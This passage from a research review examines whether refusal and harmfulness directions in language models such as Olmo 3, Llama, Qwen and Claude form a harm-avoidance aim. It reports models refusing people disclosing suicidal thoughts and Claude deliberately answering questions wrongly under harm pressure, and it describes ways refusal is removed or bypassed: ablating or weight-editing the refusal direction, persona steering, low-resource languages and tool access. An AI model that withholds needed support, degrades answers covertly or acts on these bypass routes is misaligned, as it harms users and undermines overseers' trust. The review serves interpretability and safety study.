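Judgement kept responding to more of the moral content as the subspace widened, while the effect on refusal levelled off after three dimensions. Swapping random directions had almost no effect. Swapping only the harmfulness direction gave a transfer to refusal of 0.33, at least as much as swapping all 16 moral dimensions together. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in Olmo 3 depends on harm but not on most of the model's other moral knowledge.

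Harm is a fair description of the moral content that affects refusal, but it leaves most of the effect unexplained. About 76 percent of what moves the refusal signal lies outside the 16 moral dimensions, and swapping the harmfulness direction alone misses about two thirds of the effect. The rest could come from the topic of the request, its wording, or kinds of harm that a single direction doesn't capture.

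The illusion that Makelov and colleagues describe probably did not cause the result. In the first 23 pairs, the effects of swapping the moral subspace and swapping everything else added up to roughly the effect of the full swap, and neither exceeded it.

The sample size is a bigger problem. In the comparison Reblitz-Richardson tested, the moral subspace's transfer to judgement exceeded its transfer to refusal by 0.21, but the 95 percent interval, −0.07 to 0.39, includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that settling the matter would take about 140 pairs. The evidence for the plateau in refusal is stronger, because its interval at 16 dimensions, 0.13 to 0.41, excludes both zero and the figure for judgement. But a replication with 19 new pairs was inconclusive on its own.

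These are also measurements of internal signals, which may not show up in the model's replies. Olmo 3 refused 62 percent of one set of harmful requests. In another set, the intent became worse from level to level while the wording stayed much the same. There, the refusal rate did not rise steadily, and it was only about 17 percent at the worst level. We would expect this if refusal depended more on how a request looks than on what the user intends.

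A second experiment makes the separation between judgement and refusal less clear. Reblitz-Richardson ablated the moral-judgement direction at one layer while Olmo 3 replied to 100 harmful requests. Twelve replies changed from an answer to a refusal and none changed the other way, whereas ablating five random directions changed nothing. Moral judgement may feed into refusal, or this direction may just lie close to the refusal mechanism. Ablating the refusal direction at the same single layer turned 17 refusals into answers, but it also turned 33 answers into refusals. Removing the refusal direction by editing the model's weights did stop refusals, so the effect depends on how researchers remove it.

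### The other model families

In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal seems to depend on moral content much more broadly. At layer 12, the transfer from the moral subspace was 0.85 for refusal and 0.79 for judgement, while the harmfulness direction alone gave 0.59. The figures for Olmo 3 at that layer were 0.43 and 0.53, so part of the contrast with the table above comes from measuring at a different layer.

An ablation test supports the difference between the families. Removing Llama's refusal direction lowered its accuracy on moral questions from 75 to 60 percent, while removing random directions of the same size left it at about 75. Olmo 3 and Qwen2.5-7B lost no more accuracy than they did when random directions were removed. The ablation also eliminated only about half of Llama's refusals, but all of the other two models' refusals. If a refusal direction can carry general moral content in one model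 and little in another, the name "refusal direction" covers more than one kind of state.

Refusal in Qwen2.5-7B responded to more than the harmfulness direction, with a transfer of 0.54 against 0.38, but 19 pairs were too few to tell whether it responded to as much moral content as judgement did. The evidence is only correlational for GPT-OSS-20B, whose own reasoning can reverse its refusals. Within that reasoning, the refusal direction had a cosine of 0.49 with the harmfulness direction and 0.13 with the rest of the moral subspace. Reblitz-Richardson has not run the patching test on that model.

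### Tracing refusal back to particular concepts

Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, worked backwards from the refusal direction in Gemma-2-2B. They measured the projection onto this direction at layer 15 and computed a gradient showing how small changes to the activations at layer 5 would raise or lower it. They then used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that pointed the same way as the gradient. Features are components of the activations, and many correspond to recognisable concepts.

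One test used a request for a strategy for hugging a person, which Gemma normally answers. The features that would push Gemma most strongly towards refusal concerned sexual content, sexual violence and domination, while those that would push it away from refusal concerned social gestures, greetings and farewells. Adding one feature from the first group made Gemma refuse, and randomly chosen features had smaller effects on the refusal signal.

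The most useful comparison comes from a request about getting a client to pay for a service. When the researchers added a feature for scams, Gemma declined to explain how to scam people, as if that had been the request. When they added the refusal direction, Gemma also declined, but its reply called charging for a service a legitimate business practice. The scam feature seems to have changed how the model interpreted the request, while the refusal direction mostly changed how it responded. This fits the division between harmfulness and refusal that Zhao and colleagues found using other methods.

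This is still a small piece of evidence. In the comments, one author called the three test requests "very cherry-picked" and said the method suits requests near the border between answering and refusing. Another commenter objected that a model's stated reason for refusing is poor evidence of the cause. The author agreed in general but noted that the reasons here matched the specific features added.

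*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Claude will advertise either product alone but not the combination, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. The refusal therefore can't depend only on a dangerous word in the request.

More generally, Anthropic's researchers found features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in computer systems, which were active mostly on ordinary documents. These fed into features for many kinds of harmful requests, which were active mainly in conversations. Those features fed into refusal features. Feature sets learned from pretraining text alone contained very few refusal features. The researchers suggest that a model learns about separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects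 them to each other and to refusal. This hypothesis agrees with the history of Olmo 3, but the researchers did not follow Claude through training.

They also suspect that the "refusal direction" in earlier studies represents harm in general. Zhao and colleagues' bomb result is evidence against this, at least in the models they tested, because adding the direction made those models deny that a bomb could cause harm.

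### From a small trigger to a refusal

Each attention module has several heads that work in parallel. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) looked for the heads that turn a detected topic into a refusal by swapping one head's activation at a time between matched sensitive and harmless prompts. Giving the sensitive prompt the activation from the harmless one tests whether the head is necessary for refusal, and the reverse swap tests whether it is sufficient.

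In Qwen3-8B, one head in the middle of the network stood out on both tests. It attended to the sensitive words in a prompt, and switching it off weakened the contribution of five of the six later heads Frank examined. Those later heads attended mostly to formatting and strengthened an existing signal. Frank describes the arrangement as a trigger followed by amplifiers, and found something similar in Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B.

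The name "trigger" overstates how much one head controls refusal. Swapping the Qwen head closed only about 1 percent of the gap between the sensitive and harmless prompts. In Phi-4-mini, switching off the trigger head left 32 of 33 replies as refusals, while intervening on ten heads across several layers left 8. Refusal is also spread out in Olmo 3, where the 67 most important heads together supply 80 percent of attention's contribution to the refusal signal. In some models, part of the signal also comes from much earlier layers. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) finds that in Qwen3-4B and a Mistral model, one attention component 7 to 10 layers earlier contributes more to the refusal direction than many nearby ones.

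At the other end of the process, the refusal direction can consist largely of features for how a refusal is worded. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* split a refusal direction into features by comparing refusals with wrong answers. It found features for hedging, polite phrasing, official language, apology and the usual opening word of a refusal. Only the opening-word feature carried the causal effect. This direction looks much more like the start of a learned reply than a concern about what happens to anyone.

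### The training method changes the mechanism

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse. They used three methods: imitation of example replies, imitation of replies preceded by reasoning about whether the request was safe, and ORPO, a form of preference optimisation. In all three models, the refusal directions from plain imitation and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from training on reasoning.

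The models also behaved differently. The figures for Gemma show the tradeoff most clearly.

| Training method (Gemma-2-9B) | Harmful answers to disguised harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Imitation with reasoning | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| ORPO | 3.4% | 31.6% |

Training on reasoning led to fewer mistaken refusals than plain imitation in all three models. This is consistent with reasoning making refusal depend more on the content of a request and less on alarming words, but the behaviour alone doesn't prove it. ORPO protected best against disguised requests, but the method may not be the only cause, because its training set was different and had 11,179 prompts instead of 20,000.

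Refusal training can therefore produce different mechanisms in different models. If we found a harm-avoidance objective in one of these Gemma models, we could not assume that the other two had it.

### One objective in two parts?

The hospital planning system showed that an objective can lie in how a system's parts work together. The harmfulness and refusal directions could likewise together amount to an aim to avoid harm, even if neither is an objective by itself. The model's judgement of whether a request is harmful would be the standard, and the connection from that judgement to refusal would make the model act on it.

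The best evidence for this comes from a case in which Claude withholds help without refusing. In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-option questions, all of which it answered correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, its accuracy fell to 48.1 percent. In about 93 percent of cases, a feature that marks the correct answer was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one, so the model usually had the information.

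Goel and colleagues traced the errors to an interaction between features that detect harm and a feature they call "refuse and redirect", which is normally active when Claude declines a harmful request and offers an alternative. Together, these features kept certain attention heads from attending to the correct answer. Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature brought accuracy back to 93 percent. The features that produce refusals can therefore also produce wrong answers, so their effect is more flexible than a fixed "I cannot" response.

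A second piece of evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, where a disguised request led Claude to begin a harmful answer. After a sentence, Claude stopped and declined. A system that aimed to avoid harm should do something like this, and measurements taken only before the reply could not reveal this behaviour.

Both results also have a simpler explanation. Guessing between two options would give about 50 percent accuracy, so the harm signal seems to have made Claude's choice random rather than reliably wrong. Random answers do keep information from the user, but any interference with the heads that select answers would have the same effect. Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the correct answer also did not consistently restore accuracy, perhaps because the judgement of harm is spread over many features. Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary.

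In the interrupted answer, the features for making a dangerous device became active only after Claude had written the relevant words itself. The harmful-request features then became active, and Claude refused at the start of the next sentence. A trigger that fires late would have the same effect, so this sequence doesn't require an aim that persisted while the model was complying.

The rest of the evidence mostly favours a learned trigger and response. The response comes largely from later training, and the base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of Goel and colleagues' questions correctly despite the harmful intent. In Olmo 3, refusal does not depend on much of the moral content that the model uses in its judgements, which would be odd if refusal reflected a general aim to prevent harm. There may also be more than one trigger-response pair. *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell* (2026),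 a preliminary report on small chat models, describes two nearly perpendicular refusal directions for two categories of harm, one of which seems to encode mainly vocabulary.

The trigger does have to be fairly sophisticated. It responds to a danger that Claude must infer from two harmless products, and in Llama it seems to respond to moral content well beyond harm. A trigger that responds to enough of a reply's consequences becomes hard to tell apart from an aim. But people can judge skillfully when a rule applies without caring about its purpose. A customs officer, for example, may be very good at spotting forbidden goods and indifferent to why they are forbidden.

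The two readings predict different behavior when refusing would do more harm than answering. For example, someone who has already mixed bleach and ammonia and asks what to do needs an answer quickly. An aim to avoid harm should make the model more willing to help as the danger grows, while a trigger that responds to danger should make it more likely to refuse. The tracing studies did not include such cases. A useful version of the experiment would strengthen the harmfulness direction during an emergency request and check whether the model gives more urgent advice or stops giving advice. Until someone runs it, a trigger and a response is the better description of the two directions, because it explains the same results with fewer assumptions.

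## The same request in different languages, personas and interfaces

If a chat model has an aim to avoid harm, that aim should survive changes that don't make a request any less harmful, such as translating it. A direction may be stable across these changes in two ways. Projections onto it may still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and it may still cause the model to refuse the harmful ones. The first can hold without the second, so both need to be checked.

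### Translated requests

Wang, Wang and colleagues translated Arditi and colleagues' English requests into 13 other languages (*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, 2025). Ablating a refusal direction computed from the English requests sharply reduced refusals in all 13. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests worked about as well, and the directions for different languages were roughly parallel.

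Yoruba, a West African language, was the exception. Without any intervention, the three main models answered 57 to 83 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with less than 10 percent in English. Adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B eliminated harmful answers in most languages, but in Yoruba it only reduced them from 58 to 28 percent. Wang and colleagues therefore limit their claim to languages in which a model already refuses reliably.

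Yoruba was also the only language in the study that was clearly low-resource (with little text available for training). In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model answered 5 percent of harmful requests in English, 25 percent in Belarusian, 88 percent in Bashkir and 92 percent in Tajik. The Belarusian refusal direction transferred well to most of the other languages. The Bashkir and Tajik directions did not reliably reduce refusals in any language, including their own.

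Ablation can't raise the share of answered requests much when it is already around 90 percent, so Ivanova measured how much of the remaining gap it closed:

effect = (share answered after − share answered before) / (1 − share answered before)

Ablating the English direction closed nearly all of the gap in Belarusian. Ablating the Bashkir direction on Bashkir requests made the model refuse more, and the share of answered requests fell from 88 to 72 percent. This is an effect of −1.30, which looks large because the gap was only 12 points to begin with.

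The Bashkir and Tajik directions may have failed because of how researchers find directions. If a model answers nearly all harmful requests as well as harmless ones, the difference in means captures little about refusal. Adding the English direction still cut harmful answers from 88 to 41 percent in Bashkir and from 92 to 43 percent in Tajik, even though it differed from each language's own direction.

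### Does the model miss the harm or fail to act on it?

Wang and colleagues suggest that models refuse less in some languages because harmful and harmless requests form less distinct clusters there. But their clustering measure doesn't track refusal closely. In Llama-3.1-8B, Yoruba scored better than German, although the model answered 83 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5 percent in German.

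Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested the explanation more directly in three models and 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9 percent in low-resource ones. But a direction computed from ten high-resource languages separated harmful from harmless requests in the other languages too. For most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had at least an 85 percent chance of scoring higher on this direction than a randomly chosen harmless one.

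A direction can rank harmful requests above harmless ones and still fail to trigger refusals if all the scores are lower in another language. Suppose harmful requests in English score between 6 and 8, harmless ones score between 0 and 2, and the model refuses anything above 5. If every score is 4 points lower in Swahili, harmful requests score between 2 and 4 and harmless ones between −4 and −2. The direction still separates them perfectly, but the model refuses none of them. Aziz and colleagues found such a downward shift for harmful requests. One or two labelled examples of each type in the new language were often enough to find a better threshold for separating the two.

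The shift doesn't explain every failure, because adding the direction still left some harmful requests unrefused. It is also unclear what the scores measure. Aziz and colleagues call theirs a harmfulness direction, but removing it nearly eliminated refusals in Qwen, and they computed it at the final token, much as Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction. A low score might therefore partly reflect that the model is about to answer.

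Even so, the language results are weaker evidence against an objective than the refusal rates make them seem. Someone who wants to avoid causing harm may still help with a harmful request in a language they barely understand, and a lower score could reflect this kind of uncertainty. This explanation is less plausible when the model gives a competent answer, since it must have understood the request.

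### Refusal under a different persona

Changing the persona, the character a model plays in a conversation, doesn't change the request. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) computed a "compliant persona" direction by comparing instructions to be compliant and instructions to be the opposite. They added this direction while two models responded to 313 harmful requests.

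| Intervention | Refusals in Llama-3.1-8B | Refusals in Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona direction added | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Added, then projected out at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Added, then projected out at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Added, with a random direction projected out at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

The recovery at layer 20 is less informative than the recovery at layer 22, because the researchers added the persona direction at layer 20 and projecting it out there mostly undoes the addition. By layer 22, two more layers have processed the altered activations, and removing the persona direction still restores most refusals, while removing a random direction does not.

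The cosine between the persona and refusal directions was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona does not simply cancel the refusal signal. The cosines show that the two directions are not exactly opposite, but they do not rule out partial cancellation. Cosine does not measure length, and a long enough persona vector could still subtract a good deal from the refusal signal.

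They also found that adding the refusal direction at an early layer didn't bring refusals back in Llama (2.6 percent), while adding it at layer 22 partly did (42.8 percent). They infer that the model still computes a refusal but the persona stops the model from expressing it. However, adding the direction early may cause problems of its own, so they base their main claim on projecting out the persona.

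The biggest limitation is that most of the altered Llama's lost refusals were not replaced by clear answers. It answered 42.2 percent of the harmful requests, but 56.2 percent of its outputs were degenerate, a category that covers incoherent text and partial leaks. In Qwen, degenerate outputs rose from 25.9 to 38.0 percent, and actual answers from 5.1 to 30.0 percent.

The persona is also an awkward test of whether refusal depends on character, because its defining trait is compliance. One of the prompts used to elicit it asked for facts without warnings or caveats. A persona defined by a different trait would be a better test.

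Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) provide a broader measure in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three models play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and subtracted the average activation across the roles from the average for the default assistant. Projections onto the resulting axis show how close a model is to its usual character. Coding help and other well-defined tasks kept the models near the assistant end, but emotional conversations and questions about the model's own nature made them drift away. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within their normal range along the axis prevented this.

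Ordinary conversation can dislodge the default persona, so it is a weak basis for a stable aim. But refusal isn't the same as being the assistant. Zhong and Li computed a similar axis, and its cosine with the refusal direction was only about −0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen.

### Directions that change meaning during a conversation

Even when a direction can still be read, it may no longer mean the same thing. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. When they replayed a conversation in which an AI discusses its own consciousness, answers to basic science questions stayed on the correct side, but answers about whether the model has conscious experiences switched sides.

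When Lampinen and colleagues gave the model a script it had not written, in which two AIs argued about whether they were conscious, the readings still flipped back and forth with the role the model was playing. Science fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a language model becoming conscious. They think this reflects role-play rather than a lasting change in what the model believes.

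They also found a direction for ethical answers that reversed after the model was told to treat the day as "opposite day" and give wrong answers. They suspect that this simple version of the direction tracked which answer was appropriate in the conversation, rather than ethics. They therefore included opposite-day examples when fitting the factuality direction for their main experiments, but it still flipped on topics relevant to the conversation.

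The study did not test harmfulness or refusal, and it covered only a few conversations. It also measured activations after supplying an answer, so it can't show that the flipped representations caused the model's answers. But researchers usually find harmfulness directions using single requests, and the results are a reason not to assume that the same projection still means "harmful" after twenty turns of role-play.

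### When the model can act

Chat models increasingly work as agents, which use tools to search files, send messages or make payments. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, compared how eight models handled the same harmful tasks in conversation and with tools. They used five conditions to find out which part of the change mattered:

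- Conversation: the model has no tools, and its instructions ask for an ordinary text reply.
- Agentic framing: the instructions encourage tool use, but the model still has no tools.
- Tools visible: the model can see the tools needed for the harmful task, but a further instruction asks it to reply in text.
- Tools visible, milder framing: the same, without the earlier instruction to make a tool call, which conflicts with the request for text.
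- Action: the model has the tools and an explicit instruction to carry out the task.

| Refusal rate | Conversation | Agentic framing | Tools visible | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
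| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% |

Refusals fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points from conversation to action. Agentic framing alone made little consistent difference, but the mere presence of the tools accounted for 35 to 88 percent of the total drop, or 23 to 62 percent with the milder framing.

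A harm direction computed from conversations still separated harmful from harmless tasks in the tool condition, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.91, where 0.5 is chance. But the models represented harm somewhat differently in the two settings. The cosine between the two harm directions ranged from 0.22 to 0.71, and in seven of the models, partly different neurons contributed to them.

Rodríguez and colleagues then plotted each model's refusal rate against the strength of its harm signal. They defined the refusal threshold as the signal strength at which the model refuses half the time. In conversation, five of the eight models had thresholds below the signal for every harmful task, so they refused even the mildest ones. With tools, every model's threshold was higher and fell within the range of signals for the harmful tasks. Refusal rates in the two settings differed most, by 43 to 98 percentage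 points, on the third of tasks with the weakest harm signals.

This suggests that the models detect harm when they use tools but need a stronger signal before they refuse. But the comparison assumes that the same projection represents the same amount of harm in both settings, and having tools moved the activations along many directions besides the harm direction. As with low-resource languages, a change in the projection's scale could look like a change in the refusal threshold. The researchers also measured harm at the decision token, where their harm and refusal directions were closely aligned, so part of the "harm" signal may have been an early sign of the model's response.

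The researchers also measured refusal differently, using another model to judge the replies in conversation but checking whether the model had called the relevant functions in the tool conditions. This could explain some of the gap, but probably not a fall from 94 to 10 percent. They also turned off reasoning modes where possible, so the results may not apply to models that reason before acting.

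### Restoring the refusal signal

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in five models, again including Llama-3.1-70B. When given tools, each model made unsafe tool calls for between 10 and 52 percent of the harmful requests it refused in conversation. The refusal signal was weaker with tools in four of the five models, and a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls in all five.

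Restoring the projection onto the refusal direction to its value in conversation stopped 13 to 34 percent of the unsafe calls in four models and 90 percent in Gemma-3-27B, mostly because the models made no call at all. Of the calls they still made, at least 80 percent were unsafe. This suggests that the weakened signal is not the whole explanation. The direction seems to affect whether a model acts more than which action it chooses.

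A switch would behave that way, but an aim to avoid harm should also help a model choose a safe action over an unsafe one, such as looking up a public record instead of a private one. However, Gupta and colleagues may not have found the best direction in every model. Ablating their direction increased refusals in Qwen3-14B and Gemma, the opposite of what removing a refusal direction should do. Only the direction for Cohere's Command R passed their check for side effects on harmless requests.

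### Should an aim to avoid harm apply more strongly to actions?

A model that makes a fraudulent payment usually does more direct harm than one that only describes how to make it. A model that aims to avoid harm should be at least as restrained when it can act as when it can only talk, yet every model in both studies became less safe when given tools. Refusals look more like a habit that models learn in conversation and that other settings trigger less reliably. Belrose and Pope's view of goals as collections of learned responses predicts this.

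But people have goals that don't guide their behaviour in every situation. Someone who is careful with cash may spend freely with a card and still sincerely want to save money. We would normally say this person has the goal but doesn't always act on it, especially if they change their behaviour when a friend points it out.

Gupta and colleagues tested something like the friend's reminder by adding explicit safety instructions. The rate of unsafe calls on previously refused requests fell from 37 to 11 percent in Llama-3.1-70B, from 25 to 3 percent in Gemma and from 63 to 39 percent in Qwen. This result is equally consistent with the models having an existing aim that they had failed to apply and with them having no such aim and just following the new instructions.

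Refusing can itself be harmful, as when someone discloses suicidal thoughts and needs support. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) found in *Risk and Refusal* that Phi-4-mini declined to engage or only deflected in 21 to 28 percent of such cases, depending on the dataset. They computed a refusal direction from ordinary harmful and harmless requests, excluding anything about suicide or self-harm, and found that it contributed to these refusals too. The same direction can therefore lead a model both to withhold dangerous help and to turn away someone who needs support.

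Ablating the direction made the models engage more, but it didn't reliably make their replies safer and sometimes made them riskier. The direction seems closer to "decline" than to "avoid harm". Removing an aim to avoid harm could also make replies riskier, but a simpler explanation is that longer, more engaged replies have more opportunities to go wrong. Guidance written with clinicians reduced both refusals and risky replies, so reducing refusals doesn't have to increase risk.

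### Could the goal belong to the persona?

Researchers may be looking for the goal in the network when it belongs to a character the network simulates. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, it makes sense to say that the Assistant wants to avoid harm even if the network has no such aim, just as characters in a novel have aims that the book does not.

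They are unsure how much of an AI's behaviour this explains, and describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network has its own alien goals and only plays the Assistant. At the other, it resembles an operating system that runs characters and has no goals at all. In between, it may have a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play. The operating-system view also allows for small additions, such as a content filter. A refusal direction could be such a filter, in which case it would be neither the Assistant's goal nor the network's.

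The persona results are weaker evidence against a goal if the goal belongs to the Assistant character. We would then expect refusals to disappear when the model plays a character who doesn't mind causing harm. The flips that Lampinen and colleagues observed are consistent with this, since the readings changed with the role the model was playing.

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin flip. On heads, the user would give the AI a harmless probability problem, and on tails, the user would ask it to help poison a city's water supply. The model continued the user's text with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. Across many versions of the test, it favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, while the version without post-training was usually close to even.

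A preference against harmful tasks therefore influenced text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. The network itself may have acquired the preference, or the Assistant's traits may have carried over into other text. Either way, a simple link from a harmful request to "I cannot" would not explain the result, because choosing how the coin lands is not a refusal. The choice looks more like favouring an outcome, although the experiment did not connect it to the harmfulness or refusal direction.

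Attributing the goal to the persona also risks making the claim impossible to test. If every failure to refuse counts as a change of character, no failure can count against the Assistant having the goal. A test would need a measure of persona that doesn't depend on refusal, and the axis that Lu and colleagues found could provide one. Researchers could check whether a model is still near the assistant end of that axis when it carries out a harmful task with tools. If it has drifted away, the Assistant may still have the goal. If it hasn't, the Assistant itself does with tools what it refuses to do in conversation. The second outcome seems more likely, because well-defined tasks were among those that kept models in their usual character.

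## Reasoning models and the question of planning

Experiments on refusal have barely addressed the last of the five tests, use in planning. A state passes if the model uses it to compare possible actions and to find a different route when the usual one is unavailable. Similarly, a driver who knows the destination and one who has only memorised a list of turns will take the same route until they reach a closed road, where only the first can find a way round.

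An ordinary chat model's refusal can't show whether the model planned it. The choice between "I cannot" and "Sure" comes at the first token of the reply, and the model would write the same "I cannot" whether it had compared the consequences of both replies or had only learned to link harmful requests with refusal words. Refusing also avoids the harm immediately, so the model never needs to look for another way to avoid it. Some planning might still take place inside the network before the first token.

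Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, which gives them room to compare options. If the harmfulness or refusal direction plays a part in planning, the chain of thought is a natural place to look for evidence of it.

### Does the reasoning settle whether the model refuses?

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open models. Three learned to reason mainly through distillation, in which a small model trains on text written by a larger one. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, learned through reinforcement learning, including training to reason about its developer's safety policies.

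The main dataset contained 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, and the researchers added another 500 borderline ones for the first experiment. Each model wrote five chains of thought per request and five answers per chain. An automatic grader scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

If a model decided before it started reasoning, the answers to a request should vary about as much within one chain of thought as across all five. If instead one chain always led to a score of 0 and another always led to 1, the standard deviation would be 0.5 across both chains but 0 within each.

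| Model | Average score | Standard deviation across all answers to a request | Standard deviation within one chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The averages exaggerate the effect somewhat, because the standard deviation of five answers tends to be smaller than that of 25 even when the reasoning makes no difference. Individual requests are more convincing evidence. For one request to the DeepSeek Llama model, three chains of thought led to refusals in all ten answers sampled from each, and the other two led to full compliance in all ten. If each answer were a coin toss, all ten answers from a given chain would agree only once in 512 times, but they agreed for all five chains.

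The reasoning affects whether these models refuse, but it may not involve comparing outcomes. In the examples that Yamaguchi and colleagues print, GPT-OSS-20B identifies a request as disallowed under a policy and concludes that it must refuse, which is closer to looking up a rule than to working out who would be hurt. Once that conclusion is in the chain of thought, the answer has little room to vary.

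The researchers also looked for the point in the reasoning where the outcome was settled. For each model, they chose 32 requests whose outcome depended almost entirely on the chain of thought. They kept the first sentence of the reasoning, then the first two, and so on, and had the model write the rest ten times from each point. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became more certain gradually. In the DeepSeek Llama model, it was often settled after one sentence, and opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes. The same openings had broadly similar effects in the DeepSeek Qwen model, which was distilled from the same teacher model.

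This is evidence against planning in the distilled models, at least on these requests. Rewording the first sentence doesn't change how much harm an answer would do, so a model that weighed the harm should usually reach the same decision either way. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may produce reasoning with "the form of deliberation without its full function". GPT-OSS-20B is a better candidate for real deliberation, but it is larger than the distilled models, so the training method may not explain the difference.

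### Removing refusal from a reasoning model

Yamaguchi and colleagues then computed two refusal directions by comparing activations from refusals with those from compliance. One direction came from the template tokens at the end of the prompt and the other from the whole chain of thought. The two had fairly low cosine similarity, which suggests that more than one direction contributes to refusal.

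Ablation made all four models comply more often, but it worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models. On 24 requests that every model normally refused, the average score after ablation ranged from 0.29 to 0.89, depending on the model and the direction. Ablation also typically lowered performance on harmless tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning by 5 to 30 percent in relative terms, whereas Arditi and colleagues had found little loss in most of the chat models they studied.

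Removing a state that the model used for planning might well cause this kind of damage, but the damage could also come from how the direction was computed. The direction came from an average over entire chains of thought, so it would include any systematic difference, such as length or tone, between reasoning that ends in refusal and reasoning that ends in compliance. Removing those components could make the model worse at mathematics even if refusal and planning were unrelated. Either way, the direction does worse on causal necessity here than in ordinary chat models, because that test requires the model's other abilities to survive the ablation.

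### Steering the answer and steering the reasoning

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the direct effect of steering on the answer from its effect through the reasoning. They steered the same DeepSeek Llama model away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses, and varied what happened to the chain of thought. Their direction was the difference in means between refused harmful requests and harmless ones, so it mixes refusal with harmfulness.

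| Steering during the answer | Chain of thought | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Regenerated under steering | 94% |
| No | Regenerated under steering | 48% |

Steering had much more effect when it could also change the reasoning. Reasoning written under steering reversed nearly half of the refusals even after the researchers had turned the steering off, so part of the effect comes from the text itself. If the altered reasoning and the steering of the answer worked independently, we would expect the two together to reverse about 68 percent of refusals (1 − 0.61 × 0.52), but they reversed 94 percent. That would make sense if both influence the same decision and many refusals are reversed only when the two are combined.

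Yang and colleagues describe the chain of thought as actively counteracting the steering, because steering was less effective when the original reasoning was kept than when it was removed. But the model had written that reasoning before the steering began, so it couldn't have been responding to the steering by finding another way to refuse. When the model wrote new reasoning under steering, it nearly always complied.

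That result doesn't show that the model lacks an aim either. If the direction were an aim to avoid harm, subtracting it would weaken the aim, so the model would have less reason to look for another way to achieve it. A fair test would leave the direction alone and block the usual means of avoiding harm.

The numbers also come from one model and from whichever layer worked best. Yang and colleagues noticed that the original reasoning tended to stress ethical reasons for refusing, while the steered reasoning left them out. They didn't check this across all the samples or test whether the steps giving those reasons caused the refusals. The reasons could be part of how the model decides, or the model could write them once it is already heading towards a refusal.

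### Signals that appear during the reasoning

A refusal signal can stay high for most of a chain of thought and still fail to produce a refusal. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it at every token of the reasoning. In several models that often gave harmful answers, the probe's score rose, stayed high and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Models with better safety records showed little or no drop. Switching off about 3 percent of the attention heads, chosen because they lowered the score, reduced harmful answers to below 10 percent.

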